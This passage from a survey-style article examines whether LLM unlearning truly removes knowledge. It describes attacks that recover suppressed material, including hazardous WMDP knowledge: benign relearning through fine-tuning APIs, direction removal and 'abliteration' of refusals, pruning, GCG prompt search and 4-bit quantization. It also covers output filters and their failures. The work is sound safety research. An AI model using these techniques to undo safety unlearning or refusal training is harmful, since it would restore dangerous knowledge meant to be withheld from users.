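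Unlearning can leave a model giving plausible wrong answers instead of refusals. Mou, Deepak and colleagues (2025), in *FUMA*, used a method with this effect to make models forget one question each. They then gave GPT-4 five questions with the model's replies and asked which question the model had unlearned. GPT-4 was right 22.5% of the time, against 20% for guessing, so a chat user would have learned almost nothing, while an attacker with the weights could pick the right question 99% of the time. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, did find traces of unlearning in replies to unrelated prompts, though a user who knows that a model has unlearned something still has to find out what.

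However, plausible wrong answers are a poor solution when the deleted information is about a real person. Someone who asked a provider to erase their data would not want the model to invent a new biography for them.

### Whether a filter can satisfy an unlearning claim

If chat users see only text, a provider could control that text instead of changing the model. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with *Position*, makes the strongest case for this approach. Once people have downloaded a model trained on someone's private data, no later update can remove the data from their copies. Unlearning for privacy therefore makes sense only for models that have stayed with their provider, and outsiders see only the outputs of those models. An instruction in the prompt, or a filter on questions or replies, can in principle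 protect the data as well as changing the weights would.

Their experiments on TOFU supported this. An instruction to forget had no effect, but a filter that searched each reply for the forgotten authors' names blocked between 92% and 100% of the forgotten answers, depending on the size of the forget set, and let through every correct answer about the other authors. The result also points to a weakness in TOFU, since nearly every question contains the name of exactly one author.

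Results on WMDP were weaker. A reply of "B" contains nothing for a filter to inspect, so the researchers used Llama-2-7B to classify whether each question would suit a general college exam. If not, they instructed the main model to answer incorrectly. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 47.5%, about half the drop that RMU had produced.

Newer filters do much better. ICCU (Pan and Wang, 2026) groups the forget set by topic and has a language model write a refusal rule for each group. When a question resembles one of the groups, a model checks it against the rules. On WMDP's biology questions, the filter lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, an open model, from 79.6% to 27.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 46.1%. MMLU accuracy fell from 74.7% to 73.1% with the filter and to 59.9% with RMU. The comparison gives the filter an advantage, though, because Pan and Wang apparently built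 its rules from the test questions, which RMU's developers did not use. The reported forget-set sizes add up to 3,668, the number of questions in WMDP.

These results concern mild attackers. Thaker and colleagues again assumed an honest user who never adapts questions to earlier replies. Even an honest user may write in another language, which can get past a classifier. Pan and Wang trained a classifier like those from 2024 to recognise questions about two TOFU authors. It refused all of the questions in English but only 32.5% in Portuguese and 20% in Russian, while ICCU refused at least 95% in both Portuguese and Russian.

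Thaker and colleagues accepted that their filters would fail TOFU's statistical test, but considered the test too strict for hosted models because a chat user has no retrained model to compare with. That objection doesn't apply to TAS, which compares a single model's replies about one name with its replies about others. A filter with a stock refusal would probably be an easy target for TAS, although Au and colleagues attacked only models with altered weights.

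A provider that filters a hosted model can still honestly claim that users of the service cannot get certain information out of it. The provider should say which attacks it has tried. It should not claim that the model no longer contains the information, and it needs a separate test of whether outsiders can work out what it removed. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) similarly argues that descriptions of API-only methods should specify whether the methods offer suppression, robust access control or evidence of removal. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers use "unlearning" for two distinct problems and should say which one they are solving. In 2024, Thaker and colleagues thought that neither filters nor fine-tuning had definitively met the legal duty to erase.

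The most serious objection to filters is that they protect only the service they are part of. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter, and Pan and Wang acknowledge that the model still contains the knowledge. This matters for a provider that might later release the model or have its weights stolen.

A filter may also require the provider to keep what it promised to delete. Shankar and colleagues point out that unlearning by examples in the prompt requires storing forget-set content. In *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026), a second model rates each reply for leaks, and its instructions include the information to avoid. ICCU discards the original data after writing its rules. But any list of names to block identifies people who may have asked for erasure.

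In December 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". People who tried other names soon found several more that had the same effect. The Independent reported that users guessed somebody had made a request under the GDPR, but according to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. OpenAI unblocked that name, but others stayed blocked. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that many of them belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. The filter had drawn attention to the people it was presumably meant to protect. It also covered only the consumer app, so anyone using OpenAI's API could get the names without a workaround.

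Tiwary and colleagues try to hide such traces. Their sampler, GapVeil, drafts each reply with the original model and measures how much less probable the draft is under the unlearned one. A large gap suggests that the draft contains forgotten material, so the sampler discards the draft and tries again without the words it used. The user sees a fluent reply instead of a refusal. On TOFU, the researchers measured how well an outsider could tell replies to forgotten questions from other replies, from 0 (guessing) to 0.5 (perfect separation). The scores of eleven unlearning methods ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 without the sampler and from 0.11 to 0.15 with it. The sampler helped most with the methods that left the clearest traces and did not improve the best scores. The provider has to keep the original model running, and Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the weights might use the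 gap to extract the data that people had asked to delete.

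## Customers of fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning customers can have the provider train a private copy of a hosted model on examples they upload. This training may be enough to undo unlearning, even though the customers see no more of the model than a chat user does.

### What the customer controls

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a typical service. The customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, each a prompt with the reply the model should learn to give, then picks a base model and a training method. The customer can also set the number of passes over the data (epochs), the number of examples per training step (batch size) and a multiplier on the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), but not the learning rate itself. After training, the customer can query the new model through the API, as well as the versions saved after each of the last three epochs.

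Google's service for its closed Gemini models is much the same. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists settings for the number of epochs, the learning-rate multiplier and the adapter size. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the provider trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. LoRA is the best-known adapter technique.

A customer can't read hidden states, edit a layer or choose the loss function. The provider can inspect the uploaded file, log the prompts and refuse the job. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), the company continuously runs automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitors how customers use them.

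### Training data that leaves out the answers

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls this attacker the "API access adversary". The attacker has neither the original model nor the complete forget set, but can fine-tune the unlearned model. In benign relearning, the attack the paper studies, the attacker fine-tunes the model on harmless data loosely related to the forgotten material and then asks it about that material.

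The experiment works only if the training data leaves out the answers. Otherwise the model may relearn the facts from that data, and the result is not evidence of what unlearning left behind. Hu and colleagues point to an earlier study that retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked some questions that those books answer.

Their TOFU experiment used Phi-1.5, a small open model. They trained it on all of TOFU's invented authors, then used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of them. The relearning data mentioned only one book by each of the ten, and the researchers tested whether the model would name the others. After 30 steps of unlearning, the attack recovered missing titles 10% of the time with 15 steps of relearning, 40% with 30 steps, 30% with 48 and 20% with 60. Briefer unlearning was easier to reverse, with success rates above 70%. As a control, the researchers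 gave the same relearning data to a Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on TOFU. It scored 0% at every stage, so the titles must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

The rise and fall in these rates makes it hard for a real attacker to know when to stop fine-tuning. One test prompt asked for more books by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and the title to recover was "Le Petit Sultan". The model answered "Chenabao Boyoungou" after 15 steps, "Le Petit Sultan" after 30 and "Promise by the River Algiers" after 48. The researchers could pick the best stopping point because they knew the right answer, but a customer would have three plausible titles and no way to choose between them.

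In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues tried to recover the name Hermione Granger. They trained Llama-2-7b on the Harry Potter novels, quiz questions and fan discussions, then unlearned the series by training the model on versions of the same text with generic words in place of the distinctive ones. For relearning, they used one of the novels with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" deleted. The remaining text still described her friends and her school.

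The researchers then asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The unlearned model answered "Emily". After 400 steps of training on the edited book, it answered "Hermione Granger", but after 1,600 steps it answered "Dolores Umbridge", a different character. In another version, the researchers deleted only the words "Hermione" and "Ron" and left the surnames. The unlearned model had given Harry two invented friends, Sarah and Tomas. The relearned model correctly named Hermione Granger and Ron Weasley.

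A model can't learn a name from text that never contains it, so the name was still in the weights. It may have remained from the researchers' training or from Llama's original training, which almost certainly covered the series. This uncertainty makes the experiment less controlled than TOFU but closer to a real erasure request, because a provider rarely knows every place a person appears in its model's training data.

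### Recovery from public information

An attacker may not have any of the forget set, so Hu and colleagues also tested relearning from publicly available information. In one test, Llama-2-7b-chat had memorised eight paragraphs of the fifth Harry Potter novel. The relearning data was a page or two of general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4. The researchers gave the model the first half of each of 15 short passages and used ROUGE-L to compare its continuations with the book.

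For the other test, the researchers picked 15 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 write general background from public articles on related subjects. GPT-4 then checked the text and removed anything that answered the questions. The test consisted of 70 WMDP questions without their answer options, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10.

The table gives the scores after unlearning and after relearning. Gradient difference and KL minimization are versions of gradient ascent that add a term to protect the retain set. SCRUB alternates between moving the model away from its original answers on the forget set and keeping it close to its original answers on the retain set.

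| Method | Harry Potter passages, Llama-2-7b-chat | WMDP, Zephyr-7B | WMDP, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.84 | 5.92 | 3.69 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 → 0.78 | 1.27 → 6.20 | 2.41 → 4.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 → 0.53 | 1.29 → 6.13 | 1.00 → 3.03 |
| KL minimization | 0.01 → 0.51 | 2.19 → 6.14 | 2.61 → 3.93 |
| NPO | 0.03 → 0.72 | 1.29 → 4.97 | 1.38 → 3.47 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 → 0.44 | 1.06 → 5.87 | 1.06 → 3.43 |

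For NPO, the recovery fractions are about 0.85 on the Harry Potter passages, 0.79 on WMDP with Zephyr, and 0.90 on WMDP with Llama. Several other WMDP scores ended up higher than before unlearning.

Some of this recovery is only a return to fluent English. After unlearning, the models often repeated fragments such as "Hed Hed Hed", which explains Harry Potter scores as low as 0.01. A Llama model that had never memorised the passages scored about 0.14, both before and after training on the same facts. Only recovery beyond roughly that level is evidence of remembered text, because general facts about Harry Potter don't enable a model to reproduce Rowling's sentences.

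The WMDP scores are harder to interpret because they don't show how much of the gain from relearning was recovered knowledge and how much was more fluent writing. Unlearning lowered Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation marked out of 10, from 7.33 to between 1.1 and 4.88, depending on the method, and relearning raised it to at least 7.0 in every case. The GPT-4 judge also seems to reward fluent writing, since it gave 8 out of 10 to a reply in which the original Zephyr made up a meaning for an abbreviation.

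A multiple-choice version of the test is more informative because the model doesn't have to write anything. A model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 24.67%, no better than guessing. Training it on gibberish left the score at 25.05%, while training it on relevant background text raised the score to 47.79%. The same kind of text in German raised it to 43.76%, so the model probably wasn't just matching phrases in the text to the answer options.

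The background may still contain hints, because GPT-4 was given the questions when writing it, much like the attacker model in the PAIR attack that Diamant and colleagues discarded. Checking the background for answers doesn't necessarily catch hints, and Hu and colleagues report no WMDP run on a model that lacked the knowledge.

Their results for RMU show how much a customer's limited access can matter:

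| Zephyr-7B | Multiple choice | Written answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After relearning | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| After resetting a layer and relearning | 40.3% | 4.84 |

Ordinary relearning recovered about 80% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but less than a tenth of the lost performance on written answers, where the model mostly repeated a single token. To get usable text, the researchers had to zero out the layer that RMU had corrupted before training. A fine-tuning customer can't do that, so the last row of the table describes an attacker who has access to the weights.

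### Why harmless data brings knowledge back

Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearned text can return because unlearning lowers the probability of each word but may leave the associations between words intact. To test this, they had Llama-2-7b memorise and then unlearn lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark". When they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model began to produce "Mark" again. If the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, it came back in 8% of tests after 7 retraining steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. If it had occurred only once, it never came back.

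This suggests that relearning data should be about the same subject as the forgotten material. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark of relearning attacks, reports that the attacks work better when the two overlap more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) disputes this because *BLUR*'s datasets differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of related data disappeared. On a Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as facts about Harry. However, the measure was how much wording the replies shared with the original model's, so a model that had merely stopped writing gibberish would also score higher.

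Their own experiment on TOFU is more convincing. They made Llama-2-7b-chat forget ten authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names with two kinds of data. One was other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other was questions asking for the full names of different authors, worded almost like the forgotten questions. To score the similarity of two sentences, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracted the result from 1. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for those about the same authors.

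With all three unlearning methods tested, questions about the forgotten authors recovered names less well than similarly worded questions about other people. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the forgotten authors recovered nothing, while those about other people brought names back within a few steps. Neither kind recovered any names from a model retrained without the ten authors.

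Yoon and colleagues trace this to the stock phrases in TOFU's answers. Many answers begin with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed those words more than the names that followed. Training on any author's full name restores the phrase, and the forgotten name can then follow it. The paper proposes rewording the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, so that suppressing one phrase isn't enough. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, no names came back, and the model kept more of what it was supposed to remember.

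*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account that allows for both explanations. Training on one text changes the probabilities of others through shared weights, so it can make forgotten answers more likely even if the training text never mentions them. The account applies to knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning, as with TOFU, but not to knowledge from its original training, which WMDP tests.

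### From local runs to hosted services

In all the relearning experiments described so far, the researchers trained open models locally. Hu and colleagues treat this as equivalent to an attack through a hosted service. Their algorithm lets the attacker train the model "either through public finetuning API oracle or local finetuning", but they report no run on a hosted service. The equivalence is plausible because a service performs the same basic operation, though several differences could change the results.

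The customer has less control over training. The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size, so a customer with 100 examples, three epochs and a batch size of 10 gets 30 steps. The customer can therefore aim for the peak in the TOFU results, but can't save and test the model at every step. OpenAI also requires prompts paired with replies, while the Harry Potter and WMDP data were running text. Hu and colleagues suspect that the form of the data matters for models trained to answer questions.

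A service that trains only an adapter may offer little protection. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA brought names back faster than training all the weights, but they used a learning rate 50 times higher for LoRA, which may explain part of the gap. Cost is hardly an obstacle either. OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens to train GPT-4o in 2024, so one pass over a couple of pages of Harry Potter facts would have cost a few cents.

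The models in these experiments were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and many performed poorly after unlearning. No provider could sell a model that scores 1.1 on MT-Bench. A provider would have to use lighter unlearning, which was easier to reverse in Hu and colleagues' tests.

The closest evidence from real services concerns copyrighted books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro through their providers' APIs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 through a service called Tinker. They used Haruki Murakami's novels to train the models to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of 51 books by 32 other authors. For each book, they pooled 100 attempts at every passage and counted the words in runs of at least five that matched the original.

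Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of an average book by this measure, in runs of no more than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 49% on the books by other authors. About three quarters of the matching words were in runs of fewer than ten words, but the longest run exceeded 460. In a smaller test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels recovered about as much text as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on computer-generated stories recovered very little. Liu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning a model on text from its original training data reactivates other text it has memorised.

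The providers had trained these models to suppress long quotations, but none of the models had undergone unlearning for the books. The study shows that harmless data can pass through a commercial fine-tuning service and bring back suppressed text on a large scale. It did not test whether the same would happen to a large hosted model after careful unlearning.

### Why screening the data helps little

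A provider can screen uploaded files and refuse those that contain forbidden material. This works against a customer who uploads the forgotten facts, but in benign relearning the file contains nothing forbidden. An honest customer could also upload an edited children's novel, general biology text or a list of other people's names. Yoon and colleagues point out that a provider might catch data on the same topic as the forget set, but would have much more trouble with data that resembles it only in sentence form. Refusing all such files would turn away legitimate customers.

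The customer need not intend harm. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its own staff could bring back facts about someone whose data the provider had unlearned, perhaps without either side noticing. *BLUR* likewise warns that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally undo unlearning.

The provider has a better chance of catching the problem after training, because it knows what the model was supposed to forget. It can test each customised model with several forms of the forget-set questions before releasing it. It can also keep filtering prompts and replies, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack might fail against such filters. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini's filter returned empty replies for passages from several well-known books, which lowered some of Gemini's scores.

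### The services that remain

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. It is now closing the platform. OpenAI gives the following timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
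| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new models |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* had already listed 23 October 2026 as the removal date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. So in early December 2026, only established customers can use this route, and a model trained just before the January deadline will run for little more than a week.

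Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, on a longer schedule. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the company's blog, davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers that they could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and keep using their fine-tuned models until 31 March 2027. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, customers can train until Microsoft retires the base model and use their fine-tuned models for another year after that. Google still offers fine-tuning of closed models, and its example job uses Gemini 3.5 Flash.

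Cloud companies also offer fine-tuning of open models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists four sizes of Gemma 4, and Nebius uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in its example. These services save customers from running their own hardware, but an attacker can download the same models and train them without a provider watching. A claim that unlearning withstands attacks by fine-tuning customers is therefore useful mainly for models with closed weights.

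## Holders of open weights who edit without retraining

Someone who has downloaded the weights can change any of them directly, whereas a fine-tuning customer can only upload examples for the provider to train on. They can also read the hidden states while the model processes a prompt, alter them before they reach the next layer, see the probability of every possible next token, and compute gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect a particular answer. Many of these attackers will train the model further, but they can recover a good deal of the unlearned knowledge without doing so.

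They also work in private, where no provider counts their queries or reads their prompts, so an attack that fails a thousand times before it succeeds uses only computing time. The developer gets no warning and couldn't do much with one, because taking the file off a website doesn't remove the copies on other people's disks. A released model therefore has to withstand attacks that nobody had invented when it came out. RMU's developers reported that it resisted prompt searches and attempts to read the answers from the model's hidden states, but other researchers undid it with a simple edit before the end of the same year.

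Many people can also use a model that one person has edited. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, have "abliterated" in their names. The word means that someone has removed the direction in the hidden states that makes the model refuse requests. Most of the uploaders are individuals, and some of the models have millions of downloads. These edits target refusals, but the same technique can work against unlearning.

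### The Anthropic Fellows study

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that had undergone unlearning for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

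Shone and Dunlap first changed the scoring. WMDP is normally scored by the letter the model picks. To pick the right one, the model has to retrieve the fact, match it to an option and convert that option to a letter, and unlearning may have broken only the last step. Shone and Dunlap left out the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. For example, a model that replies "D" to every astronomy question will usually pick the wrong letter. But if it is asked which planet has the shortest year and gives "Mercury" a higher probability than "Venus", "Mars" or "Jupiter", its answer is correct under the new scoring.

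The new scoring made a large difference, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study. Some checkpoints scored close to 25% on letters, the chance level, but under the new scoring 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Jang and colleagues also looked at probabilities in their prompting study, but only those of the four letters, so they could have missed knowledge that a model no longer connects with a letter.

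Anyone with the weights can score answers this way without the pre-unlearning model. The study used that model only to select questions it had originally answered correctly. As with any multiple-choice question, the method can only confirm an answer the attacker already suspects.

"Most questions" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Zephyr-7B, for example, scored 44% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions before unlearning. If it guessed whenever it lacked the knowledge to answer, about two fifths of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Whatever led it to pick those options, such as more natural wording, may have survived unlearning even if the knowledge did not.

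The better evidence comes from looking inside the models, each of which has about 460,000 neurons. In this study, a neuron is a unit that responds to the text more or less strongly and adds a vector to the hidden state in proportion to its response. Each neuron always adds the same vector, so researchers can compare its behaviour before and after unlearning to see what has changed. Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning had lowered the scores in two main ways.

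One is disruption triggered by the topic. Cybersecurity text disturbs the hidden states in a way that stops the model from working out the answer, while the model processes other text normally. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on. 新智元 reports that the methods with the most convincing scores on the ordinary test work this way.

The other is blocking near the output. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the right answer seems to form about halfway through the layers and then be suppressed just before the end. Some neurons that respond to every kind of text became 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active with TAR.

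When the researchers returned a few dozen neurons in several models to their state before unlearning, some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Actually deleting a fact takes far more work. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. 新智元 reports that it took between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When Shone and Dunlap interfered with the neurons that help the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez. Most of the unlearned checkpoints had not changed their preferred answers in this way.

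The knowledge is spread over many neurons, some of which also serve unrelated facts, while its suppression can depend on relatively few. This favours the attacker, who can switch off the suppression without locating the facts.

Resetting neurons to their original values is only moderately good evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the copied values could bring a little of the knowledge with them. A few dozen neurons can hardly contain the answers to many questions if a single fact often depends on more neurons than that, but an edit that adds nothing to the unlearned model would be stronger evidence.

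The second edit comes closer to this. On cybersecurity questions, two unlearning methods called K-FADE and CUT had shifted the hidden states in a common direction. The researchers removed that direction and changed nothing else. The share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a direction from a hidden state can't insert an answer, so the answers must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

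Resetting neurons requires the pre-unlearning model, which supplies the old values. Measuring the shift directly requires both models, because the shift is the difference between them, but an attacker can estimate such a direction from the unlearned model alone.

### Removing directions and pruning weights

Two years earlier, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) had used direction removal against unlearning in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B: the public RMU checkpoint, one they unlearned with NPO, and one they trained with DPO to refuse questions about the hazardous topics. The third served as a comparison, because unlearning is supposed to withstand attacks that defeat refusal training.

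Their version of direction removal is called orthogonalization. They gave prompts on the forgotten topic to both the original and the unlearned model and recorded the average hidden state after each layer. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction for that layer. Then, as the unlearned model answered questions, they removed the part of each hidden state *h* that lay along the direction:

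$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. The operation changes the hidden state but not the weights. For a hidden state with only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

Pruning permanently sets some weights to zero. Łucki and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each weight mattered when the model processed hazardous text and how much it mattered on MMLU, then zeroed those that mattered only for the hazardous text. In an unlearned model, the weights that react most to such text seem to be the ones that suppress hazardous knowledge, so zeroing them can bring that knowledge back. To do this, the researchers had to prune only 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model.

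They tried two other attacks that don't change the weights. The logit lens treats the hidden state after each layer as if it were the final one and reads off which answer letter the model scores highest. The second attack is an enhanced version of GCG, the prefix search that Diamant and colleagues later used. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

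| Attack | Needs the pre-unlearning model? | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | No | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Pruning | No | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Enhanced GCG | Yes | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Direction removal | Yes, for the results shown | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Direction removal undid RMU completely, with a recovery fraction of 1.01, and changed the model's MMLU score by less than a point. All three active attacks recovered more from the RMU model than from the one trained to refuse. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods share the weaknesses of refusal training, and these results support that conclusion for RMU.

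The logit lens recovered almost nothing from RMU. This apparent conflict with the other results probably comes from how RMU works. According to Łucki and colleagues, a hazardous term makes the model distort its hidden states for the rest of the prompt. Shone and Dunlap found the same kind of topic-triggered disruption. During the disruption, the model does not compute the answer, so the logit lens cannot read it from the later layers. An evaluator who only inspected the hidden states would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

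NPO is harder to assess. Its recovery fraction was only about 0.45 under direction removal and 0.31 under pruning, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning. But direction removal also lowered the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, and an attack that damages the model may fail to recover knowledge that is still there. Shone and Dunlap place NPO among the methods that let the answer form and then block it. The two studies used different subjects and different NPO models. Łucki and colleagues also used the logit lens to read only answer letters from the intermediate layers, so they would have missed answers that the model still had but no longer connected with letters.

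The scores may overstate how useful the recovered knowledge would be to an attacker. With some of the GCG prefixes, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers to WMDP questions were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that recovered the most multiple-choice accuracy didn't always make the model write usable text. Results also depend on how researchers set up the attack. Diamant and colleagues' version raised RMU's biology score on Zephyr-7B only to 36.4%.

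A downloader who lacks the original model can still attempt direction removal. Łucki and colleagues describe a version that uses only the unlearned model and compares its hidden states on hazardous prompts with those on Wikipedia text and general multiple-choice questions. They say the method works better with the original model. One likely reason is that the direction found without it also reflects ordinary differences between biology and other subjects, so deleting that direction may remove some of what the model needs to understand the question.

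Reusing existing abliteration tools would be even easier, but usually won't work. An experiment posted on LessWrong, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested checkpoints from six unlearning methods and extracted a clean refusal direction from only one. Removing that direction lowered the model's refusal rate from 98% to 0%. The other checkpoints don't seem to hide their knowledge behind this kind of refusal, so an attacker would have to find a direction specific to the unlearning.

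### Rounding the weights

Quantization is another recovery attack, and it requires no knowledge of how a model works. It stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. People routinely quantize large models to fit them on computers with limited memory, and this can accidentally undo unlearning.

The simplest form rounds every weight in a group to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

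$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where *N* is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Real weights are much smaller, but only the proportions matter. With 4 bits the step is 200/8, or 25. If unlearning moved one weight from 30 to 34, the nearest multiple of 25 is 25 in both cases, so the change disappears and the weight is the same as if unlearning had never touched it. With 8 bits the step is 200/128, or about 1.56. The old weight then rounds to 29.7 and the new one to 34.4, so most of the change survives.

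A small change can also survive 4-bit rounding if it crosses a boundary, as when a weight moves from 37, which rounds to 25, to 38, which rounds to 50. But a weight that moves by 1 crosses a boundary only about one time in 25. Unlearning methods tend to make small changes because large ones would damage the rest of the model. They typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or lower, at most about a thirtieth of the rate that Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

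The main tests come from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the books matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. All four unlearning methods include a term to protect the retain set.

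| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| KL minimization | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with a KL term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The retrained model serves as a control, which many recovery experiments lack. Rounding its weights didn't make it reproduce more of the books, so the text that reappeared in the other models must still have been in their weights. Zhang and colleagues report that, across both datasets, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Two 4-bit methods more sophisticated than rounding gave nearly the same results on the news articles.

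The percentages slightly overstate the attacker's gain. For KL minimization, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 13% to 89%. The second figure matches 75.6 divided by 85.3, the original model's score after the same rounding. Measured against the original at full precision, the recovery fraction is about 0.72, which is still most of what unlearning removed.

Rounding can also partly reverse a side effect of unlearning. Unlearning with KL minimization had lowered the model's score on related material it was supposed to remember from 66.9 to 33.7, and 4-bit quantization raised it to 51.3. Someone who compresses this model gets back some of that material along with the forgotten books, and may never notice that the model had undergone unlearning.

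As a defence, Zhang and colleagues propose making larger changes, but only to the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. Added to KL minimization, this kept the 4-bit score at 16.4 but lowered the model's score on the related material from 51.3 to 35.5. With gradient difference, the defence lowered the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2, even before rounding. The researchers found the method very sensitive to its settings. A developer who wants unlearning to survive compression may have to accept a noticeably worse model.

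The attack needs only the unlearned weights, so anyone who downloads the model can carry it out. Chat users could also benefit if the provider compresses a hosted model to save money. A developer who tests a model at full precision and then serves it in 4 bits hasn't tested the version its customers use.

### Whether the earlier version is public

Resetting neurons, the GCG search and the best version of direction removal all rely on the pre-unlearning model. That model was available in most of these experiments because they started from public models such as Zephyr-7B. Anyone who downloads one of these unlearned checkpoints can get the original too, so they could query it directly and would have no reason to attack the unlearned version.

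The results are therefore better evidence of what remains in the weights than of a practical attack. They show that the knowledge was still there, which refutes a claim of removal no matter who runs the test, but they don't establish how much an outsider could recover if the developer had never published the original model.

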